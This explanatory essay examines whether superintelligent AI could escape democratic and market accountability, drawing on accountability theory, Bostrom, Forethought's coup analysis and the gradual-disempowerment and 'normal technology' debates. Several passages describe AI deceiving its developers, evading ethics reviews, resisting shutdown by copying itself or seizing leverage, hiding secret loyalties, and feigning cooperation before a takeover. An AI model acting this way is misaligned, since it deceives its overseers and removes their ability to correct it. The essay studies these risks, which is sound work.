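# Whether superintelligent AI could escape democratic and market accountability

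## What the claim says and what accountability means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking, including strategy, invention and persuasion. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some writers argue that such a system could steer markets, scientific research and relations between states, while the voters, courts, customers and rivals who keep powerful actors in check today could neither see what it did nor stop it.

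*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that US Congress members Sanders and Casar proposed in 2026, uses a different threshold for superintelligence from Bostrom's. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The claim about accountability depends on a wide *ability gap*, meaning the distance by which an AI system exceeds the people and institutions that are supposed to oversee it. If a system only just matched people, that gap would be small.

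### Markets, science and geopolitics

For markets, suppose an AI company stops selling its best system and uses it to do its own work instead. The company could copy its AI workers at will, and they would work without breaks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, describes a few such firms outcompeting human-staffed businesses in almost any sector they enter. Regulators would still investigate at human speed, and unions would have little bargaining power because the firm would hardly need human workers.

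The scientific case in the same report concerns research on AI itself, in which a company's system helps to design its successor, which designs the next one, and so on. Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation that supposes better algorithms currently cut the computation needed for the same performance to a third each year, a threefold gain in efficiency. If the AI system raises the yearly gain to ninefold, a year's progress at the old rate takes *t* years, where 9^*t* = 3, so *t* is half a year. (This triples the yearly factor. Fitting three years of progress into each year would make the factor 27 and cut the time to four months.) The numbers are hypothetical. Outsiders can often spot a large research effort by its purchases of chips and data centres, but gains from better software leave no such evidence, whatever their actual rate.

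A government might consult a company's AI system on military planning and cyber defence because the advice is better than anything its own staff can produce. After some years, it might be unable to run critical operations without the system. The government would then depend on whoever controls the system, even though nobody had seized power and parliament still sat. Stix and colleagues present all this as what could happen if nobody governs how AI companies use their own systems, and they don't put a probability on it.

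### Influence and power

Influence means changing what others do. A weather forecaster influences how many people carry umbrellas, but anyone who distrusts the forecast can leave the umbrella at home. Power, as the sociologist Max Weber defined it, is the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on (quoted in Social Theory Applied). Power can therefore rest on money, force, office or persuasion. Because this is a probability, someone can hold power before anyone has tried to resist. Weber also held that power exists only within a relationship, according to course notes from FutureLearn, so a teacher may lose their hold over a student when the two meet in a supermarket.

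At first, the brilliant adviser has only influence over the government. Whether the government is also under someone's power depends on what happens when ministers say no. The adviser had only influence if they can go back to their own analysts without too much disruption, but if the armed forces no longer function without it, the company (or the system) had power, perhaps for some time before anyone noticed. Persuasion makes the line harder to draw. A sufficiently persuasive system might never meet resistance because it would have persuaded people beforehand, and then it is unclear how anyone would apply Weber's test.

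### What accountability requires

Many people and organisations hold power without causing alarm, largely because they have to answer for it. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must disclose its conduct, justify it to others, and face consequences they can impose. This slightly condenses the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens calls the others the *forum*, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, or one person, such as a superior or a journalist.

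Disclosure means that the actor has to tell the forum what it did, how, and with what results. Justification means that the forum can question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. The forum then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, though an actor who behaves well may never face one. Consequences can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption, but Bovens also counts the damage that publicity did to her image and career. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failing agency, and parliament may then put pressure on the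 minister.

This narrow definition excludes some things that are often called accountability. Transparency alone doesn't qualify. An AI company could publish every record of its system's behaviour and still be accountable to no one, because nobody in particular would be obliged to examine the records. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't qualify either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

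A central bank is unelected, but it shows all three parts at work. It publishes its interest-rate decisions and its reasons for them. Its governor appears before a legislative committee, whose members can ask why inflation is above target. The legislature can change the bank's mandate if the answers are unsatisfactory, and courts can review whether the bank stayed within the law. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes such expert bodies as accountable through legislative oversight, judicial review and public transparency. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can monitor the body, assess its performance and take back the authority it lent, and that all three become doubtful when the ability gap is wide.

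The same parts take a different form in a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The company publishes audited accounts, its directors face shareholders at the annual meeting, and its executives take questions from analysts. Shareholders who dislike the answers can vote against the directors or sell their shares. Lenders can ask for higher interest, and customers can buy elsewhere. This forum's concerns are narrower, though. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane observe in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) that there is little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders.

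### The democratic and the market kind

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms for holding powerful actors to account. They wrote the list for world politics, but most of the mechanisms also apply within a country. The last column, added here, sorts them into *democratic accountability*, through elections, legislatures, courts, regulators and a free press, and *market accountability*, through customers, investors, workers and rivals who can take their money, labour or business elsewhere.

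| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor stands to lose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the same organisation | Career prospects | Neither; internal |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, office | Democratic, if the state is |
| Fiscal | Funding bodies | Budget | Democratic, if a legislature holds the purse |
| Legal | Courts | Authority; in some cases liberty | Democratic |
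| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital, or cheap capital | Market |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support | Either |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Prestige, self-esteem | Both |

Elections are missing from the list because there is no global electorate, but within a country they would belong on it. Keohane's earlier article, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, lists eight accountability mechanisms and describes all of them as present in democratic societies, though not all as democratic in themselves.

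Grant and Keohane deliberately don't count every constraint as accountability. A state that holds back because it fears a rival's army is constrained but not accountable, since it owes the rival no explanation and the two share no standard of conduct. If two countries each owned a superintelligence but didn't use it for fear of the other's, the world might be fairly safe, but neither country would be accountable to the other.

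They also ask who is entitled to hold the powerful to account, and find two answers in political thought. On the *delegation* model, it is the people who entrusted the actor with power. On the *participation* model, it is the people affected by the actor's decisions. Many complaints that a body is "unaccountable" mean that it answers to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund it, but its critics want it to answer to the poor. For an AI company, the two groups could differ enormously in size, because it has few investors and its decisions might affect nearly everyone. But being affected can't be enough on its own, because that would entitle everyone who buys petrol to hold OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, to account.

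The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* offers a simpler way to distinguish the two kinds. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Market accountability relies mainly on exit, as when a customer switches brands, an investor sells or an engineer resigns. Democratic accountability relies mainly on voice, through votes, lawsuits, protests and hostile questions in parliament. The division isn't strict, since shareholders vote and citizens emigrate. Voice usually takes more time and effort, while exit works only if there is somewhere else to go. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but would find it harder to leave an economy that a superintelligence steers. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, calls it a sign of oppression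 when people can neither leave nor speak up.

### Degrees of escape

An actor can slip out of accountability at any of Bovens's three parts, and it helps to say which one has failed.

A superintelligent AI's influence may go *unseen*, so that the forum meant to hold it to account doesn't know there is anything to ask about. This could happen when a company's research accelerates without any new data centres. Sometimes the problem is *opacity*, where people could follow the system's reasoning if they had access to it or the tools to inspect it. A leak, an inspector or a disclosure law could fix this.

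People may also see the influence but be *unable to judge* it. Human institutions often face mild forms of this problem and usually rely on outside experts to solve it. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace said that a Shell oil installation bound for disposal in the North Sea held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than the company's own estimate. Newspaper readers could not tell who was right. Greenpeace later admitted a large overestimate, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. There might be no such body for a superintelligence. If people could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it, a problem called *incomprehensibility*, then even complete disclosure would not provide justification.

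Finally, the forum may see the influence and judge it harmful, yet be *unable to punish or reverse* it. Something close to this already happens with powerful states. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003, but Grant and Keohane conclude that the United States was largely immune from sanctions. Stix and colleagues imagine a similar case with AI, in which a company discovers that its AI system has been working against it only after millions of copies are running throughout the firm and its partners, too late for the discovery to be of much use.

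### Who would go unaccountable

In one version of the worry, the actor that escapes accountability is an AI system with its own aims, which needn't imply consciousness or malice. Stix and colleagues describe a system whose developers give it the broad mission of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so they trust it with harder problems and more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work down. The system gets better results by quietly avoiding them, and training rewards those results, until evasion becomes a habit that the system hides. The first people it deceives are its developers, who ought to be the first forum to hold it to account. Bovens had people and organisations in mind as actors, but his scheme can also cover an AI system, with shutdown or retraining as the consequences, which such a system would have reason to prevent.

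In another version of the claim, the AI system follows orders and the people giving them escape accountability. These people could be the system's owners or officials who have taken control of it. For example, an executive and a few trusted researchers might have unrestricted access to a model that outsiders know nothing about. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, and traditional corporate abuse needs intermediaries and leaves records, but an obedient AI system could do the work of all those people. Making the system follow instructions more faithfully would not help.

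*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the remaining version of the claim, in which many AI systems gradually displace human decisions without any of them seeking power or making a sudden leap in ability. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. If AI systems do the work, most people lose the wages that gave them some influence as customers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections and consumer choice continue but have less effect. Living standards might rise for a time, which would make the loss of influence harder to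 notice.

Kulveit and colleagues' version fits Bovens's definition awkwardly, because the definition needs an actor. Every company might disclose its decision to automate, defend it before its shareholders and win their approval, yet no forum would have reviewed the direction in which the companies together were taking society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, contrasts them with the older stories of sudden takeover and finds that the gradual scenarios share the assumption that progress in AI will continue without interruption.

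The same events can fit more than one version of the claim. In the case of the AI-staffed company that drives its human competitors out of business, the system might decide which industry to enter next, pursuing an aim its developers never gave it, or a handful of executives might decide. It is also possible that nobody decides in any useful sense, because every firm in the market has handed that decision to software and would fall behind its competitors if it took the decision back.

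## The argument from superior ability to unaccountable power

The best-known argument that a sufficiently able machine would end up accountable to nobody is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it (chapter 5), what an AI system could do with superior abilities (chapter 6), what it would want (chapter 7), and whether the default outcome is a catastrophe (chapter 8). Two arguments from 2025 reach much the same conclusion without relying on a machine turning against its makers.

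### A machine with its own aims

Bostrom calls an ability a *superpower* only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. To have a hacking superpower, for example, a system would have to be better than all the experts together, including those defending the networks, and not just better than any single expert. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of chapter 6, lists six superpowers that would matter to an AI system trying to take control.

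| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people, getting out of human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, getting out of human control |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance or spacecraft |
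| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

The system needn't start with all six abilities, because it can use some to gain others. A system that was very good at AI research but bad at dealing with people could use the research to give itself social skills. One that could earn money could pay people to do what it couldn't. So leaving a dangerous skill out of a system offers little lasting protection if the system can improve itself.

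In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers first build an AI system that helps improve its own design. Once it does most of that work itself, its abilities increase quickly. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, escapes from human control if it has to, and finally acts in the open, perhaps by killing the people who could oppose it. Until that last stage, inspectors could visit, ask questions and get satisfactory answers, so accountability would appear to be working.

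Whether anybody could still respond depends on the size of the lead. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. He thinks a project's chance of getting one depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes a few days, a project six months behind has no chance to catch up, but if it takes several decades, a number of projects will probably complete it at about the same time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it likely that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade if companies keep scaling up their systems without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a rival one year behind would lack as much progress as used to take ten years.

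Bostrom argues that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system needn't share human values. He adds that most final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove a theorem would still benefit from having more computers and from not being switched off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, because it would have a strong incentive to prevent this. It might spread copies of itself through the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade its operators to leave it on.

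### People with obedient machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did these jobs, one person might be able to seize a country without persuading anyone to help.

The simplest route to unaccountable power would be for AI systems to be openly loyal to whoever runs the institution that uses them. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out illegal orders in some circumstances.

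A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with AI systems could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could pass this loyalty on to its successors, some of which could eventually be used by the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought still considered it very difficult to give a leading system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was crude. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI systems took over AI research.

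A few people might also keep the best systems to themselves. Forethought calculates that if each copy of an AI system were as efficient as a human brain, a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Working around the clock, about five times a person's annual hours, they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. This estimate depends mostly on the assumption of brain-level efficiency. But with even a small fraction of that workforce, a small group might design weapons in secret or hack into military systems that others had deployed. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

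None of this requires a single dominant AI project or a particular political system. The danger comes from systems that do exactly what their owner wants, so it doesn't require *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than that of 2025. Nearly all its military routes also assume that armed forces have already deployed fully autonomous weapons, except for one in which somebody quickly and secretly builds a private force. Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, auditors could check AI systems for secret loyalties, and the law could limit how many military systems any one person may direct.

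### Many machines and no plan

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as institutions stop needing them, without anyone staging a takeover. Institutions now depend on people for more than their work and spending. Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so they may refuse an order that would hurt it. A government that relies on taxes needs a productive workforce and has a reason to educate it. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

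The nearest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues observe that such states can become more independent of their citizens and use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. But Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can hold up well. (Norway also still needs Norwegians to do most of its work, so it isn't a clean counterexample.)

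One remedy for lost wages would be to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their living just when it no longer needed them. Regulating AI-made culture raises a similar problem, since it gives officials more power over what people read and hear. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of the profit to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. Fewer people would train for work that machines were about to take over, which would make automation harder to reverse. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs even while the economy boomed by the usual measures.

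### Six assumptions

The three arguments draw on a common set of steps:

1. An AI system greatly exceeds the people and institutions that are supposed to oversee it (*a wide ability gap*).
2. Being better at thinking lets the system change what happens in the world, even against resistance (*ability converts into power*).
3. The system can get the funds, computers, robots and human helpers that its plans require (*access to money, machines and people*).
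4. The overseers don't see what is happening, or can't follow it, until it is too late (*concealment or incomprehension*).
5. No other state, company or AI system is strong enough to stop it (*no effective rival*).
6. The system, or whoever directs it, wants power or wants something that power would help to get (*a motive, in the AI or its owners*).
7. Therefore the system or its owners can exercise power for which nobody can make them answer.

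The first six steps are assumptions, and each version of the argument needs a different selection of them.

| Assumption | An AI with its own aims | An AI serving a few owners | Many AI systems displacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wide ability gap | Yes, over the rest of the world combined | Yes for hacking or secret weapons; less for loyal robot soldiers | No; being cheaper or slightly better is enough |
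| Ability converts into power | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through sales and efficiency |
| Access to money, machines and people | Yes, and the system has to acquire it | Yes, but the owners start with much of it | Yes, but firms and states hand it over |
| Concealment or incomprehension | Yes, until resistance is hopeless | Yes for secret loyalties, not for open ones | Helpful, but people could watch it happen |
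| No effective rival | Yes, worldwide | Yes, within one country | No; rivalry drives the process |
| A motive, in the AI or its owners | The AI's own | The owners' | Nothing beyond ordinary profit and competition |

The row on rivals is unusual because rivals can either protect people or cause the problem. A rival strong enough to intervene is a safeguard against a runaway machine or a coup, but in the gradual version, firms and states automate because their rivals do. Evidence that AI companies compete fiercely is therefore somewhat reassuring about the first two versions and worrying about the third.

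Assigning probabilities to the six assumptions can make the argument look weak or strong, depending on the number of routes to unaccountable power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true and that the six are independent. The chance that all of them hold is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If there are three independent routes, each with a 26 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.26)^3, or about 60 per cent.

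Neither figure is an estimate, because the 80 per cent is made up and the assumptions are almost certainly not independent. A system with a very wide ability gap would also find it easier to acquire money, hide its plans and outrun its rivals, so the assumptions tend to be true or false together. If they always were, the 26 per cent would become 80. If some made others less likely, it could fall as low as zero. The three routes also overlap, since all of them need ability to convert into power. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one of three routes holds, at 26 per cent each, could be anything from 26 to 79 per cent. The number of steps is also arbitrary. Splitting each assumption into two, again at 80 per cent apiece, would give about 7 per cent for the same argument. By comparison, raising every assumption from 80 to 85 per cent only moves the first result from 26 to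 38. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the assumptions depend on one another. Two of them, *ability converts into power* and *no effective rival*, can be tested to a large extent by argument alone.

### From ability to power

Bostrom claims that humans came to dominate the planet because of a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of his book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asked whether the relationship might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant is presumably cleverer but doesn't run the mouse's life.

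A participant in the reading group suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at storing knowledge and passing it on, and that general intelligence might not be the key. This weakens Bostrom's analogy but does little to weaken his conclusion, since AI systems may be very good at both. Another participant thought that if a trading program came to own a large part of the world's wealth, the world would sooner shut the stock markets and make people trade in person, on paper. Money gives power only while other people accept it. But this defence works only if people notice the problem in time, and they might not if the program hides what it is doing or they don't understand it.

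*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the objection at length. It defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is broader than Weber's definition because it doesn't mention resistance. Modern people have far more of this power than their distant ancestors, whose brains were much the same, because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another tool. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. To prevent that, they would use audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They put much less trust in giving the machine good intentions.

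They also doubt that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people helped by AI. That may be right, but accountability depends heavily on which people get that help. If a company's executives have the best systems while regulators have last year's, the ability gap is between two groups of people, and that is enough for the coup argument.

Their other main point is that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the changes in habits, workplaces and laws that must follow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Caution slows adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its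 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions, even though a hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026.

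This reply is stronger against gradual displacement than against a runaway project or a coup. Gradual displacement requires adoption across the whole economy, so slow diffusion would delay it, perhaps for decades, and give people time to respond. A runaway project or a coup might need only one company or one army. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves military AI out of its analysis because the capabilities are secret and the dynamics unusual, so it barely addresses the main route in the coup argument.

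In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on, among other things, the prospects of AI self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, to limit how fast society changes. They also think existing institutions need serious reform and that society's resilience should become a central defence against AI risks, with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio.

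Both sides now expect very capable AI but disagree about the bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company with superintelligence could use it to reduce them, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, the rules that slow AI down would be among the first things a superintelligent system or its owners would try to change. Otherwise, slow institutions protect people quite well, although nobody designed them to.

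### What no planner can predict

Some limits on a superintelligence would not depend on human institutions. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double in every period of length *d*, an initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *E*, at *t* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*). Because of the logarithm, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten doubling times, since 2^10 is 1,024. If errors doubled every two days, the forecast would reach about 20 days further, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20.

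Missing data would also limit a superintelligent AI. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and privacy rules block access to other information. Intelligence can't recover a fact that left no trace, or reveal what a minister will decide next month if the minister doesn't know yet.

Experiments also take time. A trial that measures five-year survival lasts at least five years. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because nobody would let huge numbers of unsafe cars practise on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be similarly slow to gain any knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drugs to economic policy.

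Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people already do nearly as well at both as chance allows. The AI Futures Project agrees that such a limit exists but sees no reason why it should lie at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found people and methods that do better. On persuasion, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans, though the prediction concerned the harder task of persuading people to act against their own interests. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars may show only how poorly earlier AI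 systems learned from limited data.

These limits make an all-seeing planner implausible, but power doesn't require foresight on that scale. A general who sees two days ahead has a large advantage over one who sees only one. A planner can also adjust to events as they unfold, without predicting each one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Slow experiments probably offer more protection than limits on foresight. A secret weapons programme that needs factories and test flights takes longer than one that needs only thinking, and it gives outsiders more to notice.

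### Whether rivals would stop a frontrunner

How much ability a takeover requires depends on who opposes it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks an actor with human intelligence could take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its own existence, and free of opponents. On this view, the lack of an effective rival accounts for much of the power that people usually credit to superintelligence.

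Rival companies or other AI systems might restrain a frontrunner, but the most detailed proposal concerns states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence, because a country that built one might be able to dictate terms to all others if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and since each government knows this, all should be deterred from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

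Hendrycks and colleagues describe the available measures as a ladder of escalation. A government would begin by spying on the developers' messages and phones. It could then covertly sabotage the AI system's training, for instance by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet attack secretly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, then wider hostilities. These attacks would be difficult to defend against. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still get in while the builders were at work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regard the standoff as the default, but think governments should maintain it by making clear what would provoke them, putting data centres far from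 cities, and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that states would launch such attacks. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development. Cyberattacks might not be enough. The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either of them going to war over computing that looks harmless. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how capable the other is, and AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

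They allow that attacks could happen. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The threat of sabotage may never constrain a frontrunner that hides its progress, while obvious progress could lead to war.

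Besides being overtaken or starting a war, a country in a race could lose control of its own AI system, because building advanced AI is quicker and easier for those who neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues consider this the least familiar danger of a race. A race intended to keep any one government from dominating could instead give a machine the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues share this fear and compare such a race to global Russian roulette, which is partly why they want a standoff. Rendall and colleagues also find little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race may persuade it to start.

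Sabotage works best while advanced AI needs enormous data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would create far too many targets to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either.

Even a successful standoff would mainly stop one state from ruling the others, which constrains governments without making them accountable. A president who used obedient AI systems to take over their own country might not alarm foreign governments enough to make them act, at least until the new regime threatened other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to spare data centres that merely run AI services for consumers. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid a war, but people would gradually hand over their decisions through those same services.

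## Political theory on governing an agent that knows far more

People built parliaments, courts and elections to control other people. Ministers and judges may know more than voters, but voters can usually follow their reasons once someone explains them. Rost argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed what he calls *cognitive comparability*, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Nobody needed to defend this assumption while all governments consisted of humans.

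To see what depends on the assumption, Rost imagines giving a superintelligence an official job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits the system to that job. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role, which lapses unless they periodically renew it. The system honestly tries to do what those institutions ask. Nobody is plotting a machine takeover or a coup, so if accountability breaks down even here, bad intentions can't be the cause.

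### Six tests for a superintelligent official

A proposal has to pass all six of Rost's tests. Five come from political theory. The sixth, *corrigibility*, means accepting correction or shutdown and comes from AI safety research. Rost applies each test to an existing institution before applying it to the superintelligent official.

| Test | What it takes to pass | Existing case | Result for the superintelligent official |
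|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A sentencing algorithm | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | It discloses, justifies and faces consequences | Central banks | Failure that better technology might cure |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Failure that better technology might cure, though this is contested |
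| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' review of EU bills | Structural failure; better institutions might cure it |
| Resilience | Government carries on if the system fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better institutions might cure it |

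A failure is structural if it would occur however engineers built the system, and would get worse as the ability gap widened. Rost finds four structural failures and thinks better institutions might fix two of them, those of subsidiarity and resilience. For resilience, he suggests using several systems that check one another, so that one breakdown doesn't make everything fail.

*Subsidiarity* is the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it. A superintelligence would do nearly every job better, so under this principle it would keep getting more work. Legislatures might widen its mandate because they liked the results. In a pandemic it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it had saved lives. Rost's remedies include rigid constitutional limits and independent reviewers who rule on where the mandate ends. Experience in the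 European Union suggests that such limits are hard to enforce even against human officials. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on the right to collective action. The European Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support. The rules would have allowed the Commission to proceed despite the objections.

The Roman dictatorship is an ancient precedent for corrigibility. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The people around him expected him to leave and could have punished him if he had stayed. A superintelligence, by contrast, would have to accept limits it could overcome. Rost knows of no demonstrated way to guarantee this, but he leaves open the possibility that a system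 might accept limits for its own reasons, because people's trust makes governing easier.

Rost's choice of tests may seem to guarantee his results. He took most of them from democratic theory, which values reasons that everyone can follow, and applied them to a system he had defined as far beyond everyone. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and emergency powers doing less well on corrigibility. So the tests can distinguish between institutions, but the verdict on legitimacy still follows almost directly from his definition and depends on the premise that people couldn't understand the system's reasoning.

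### Secret reasoning and reasoning beyond people

Opacity and incomprehensibility look much the same to the person a decision affects. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its opacity and limitations. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it. According to Rost, COMPAS is a simple statistical model, well within human understanding. It was opaque because the developer claimed that its workings were a trade secret, so outsiders couldn't examine it.

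Disclosure would have solved the problem, but the court couldn't compel it and settled for the warnings. The secrecy mattered because there were reasons to doubt the predictions. Journalists found substantial racial disparities in them, and researchers later found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. If a court can't find out how a program like this works, there is reason to doubt it would do well with a system that matters far more to its owners.

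Even full access to a superintelligence's reasoning might not be enough. A diligent reader can get through a difficult 200-page judgment because judge and reader think in much the same way. Rost expects that people would routinely be unable to understand a superintelligent official's reasoning. Its advantage would come from mental operations that people can't perform, so requiring it to reason in ways people can understand would remove that advantage.

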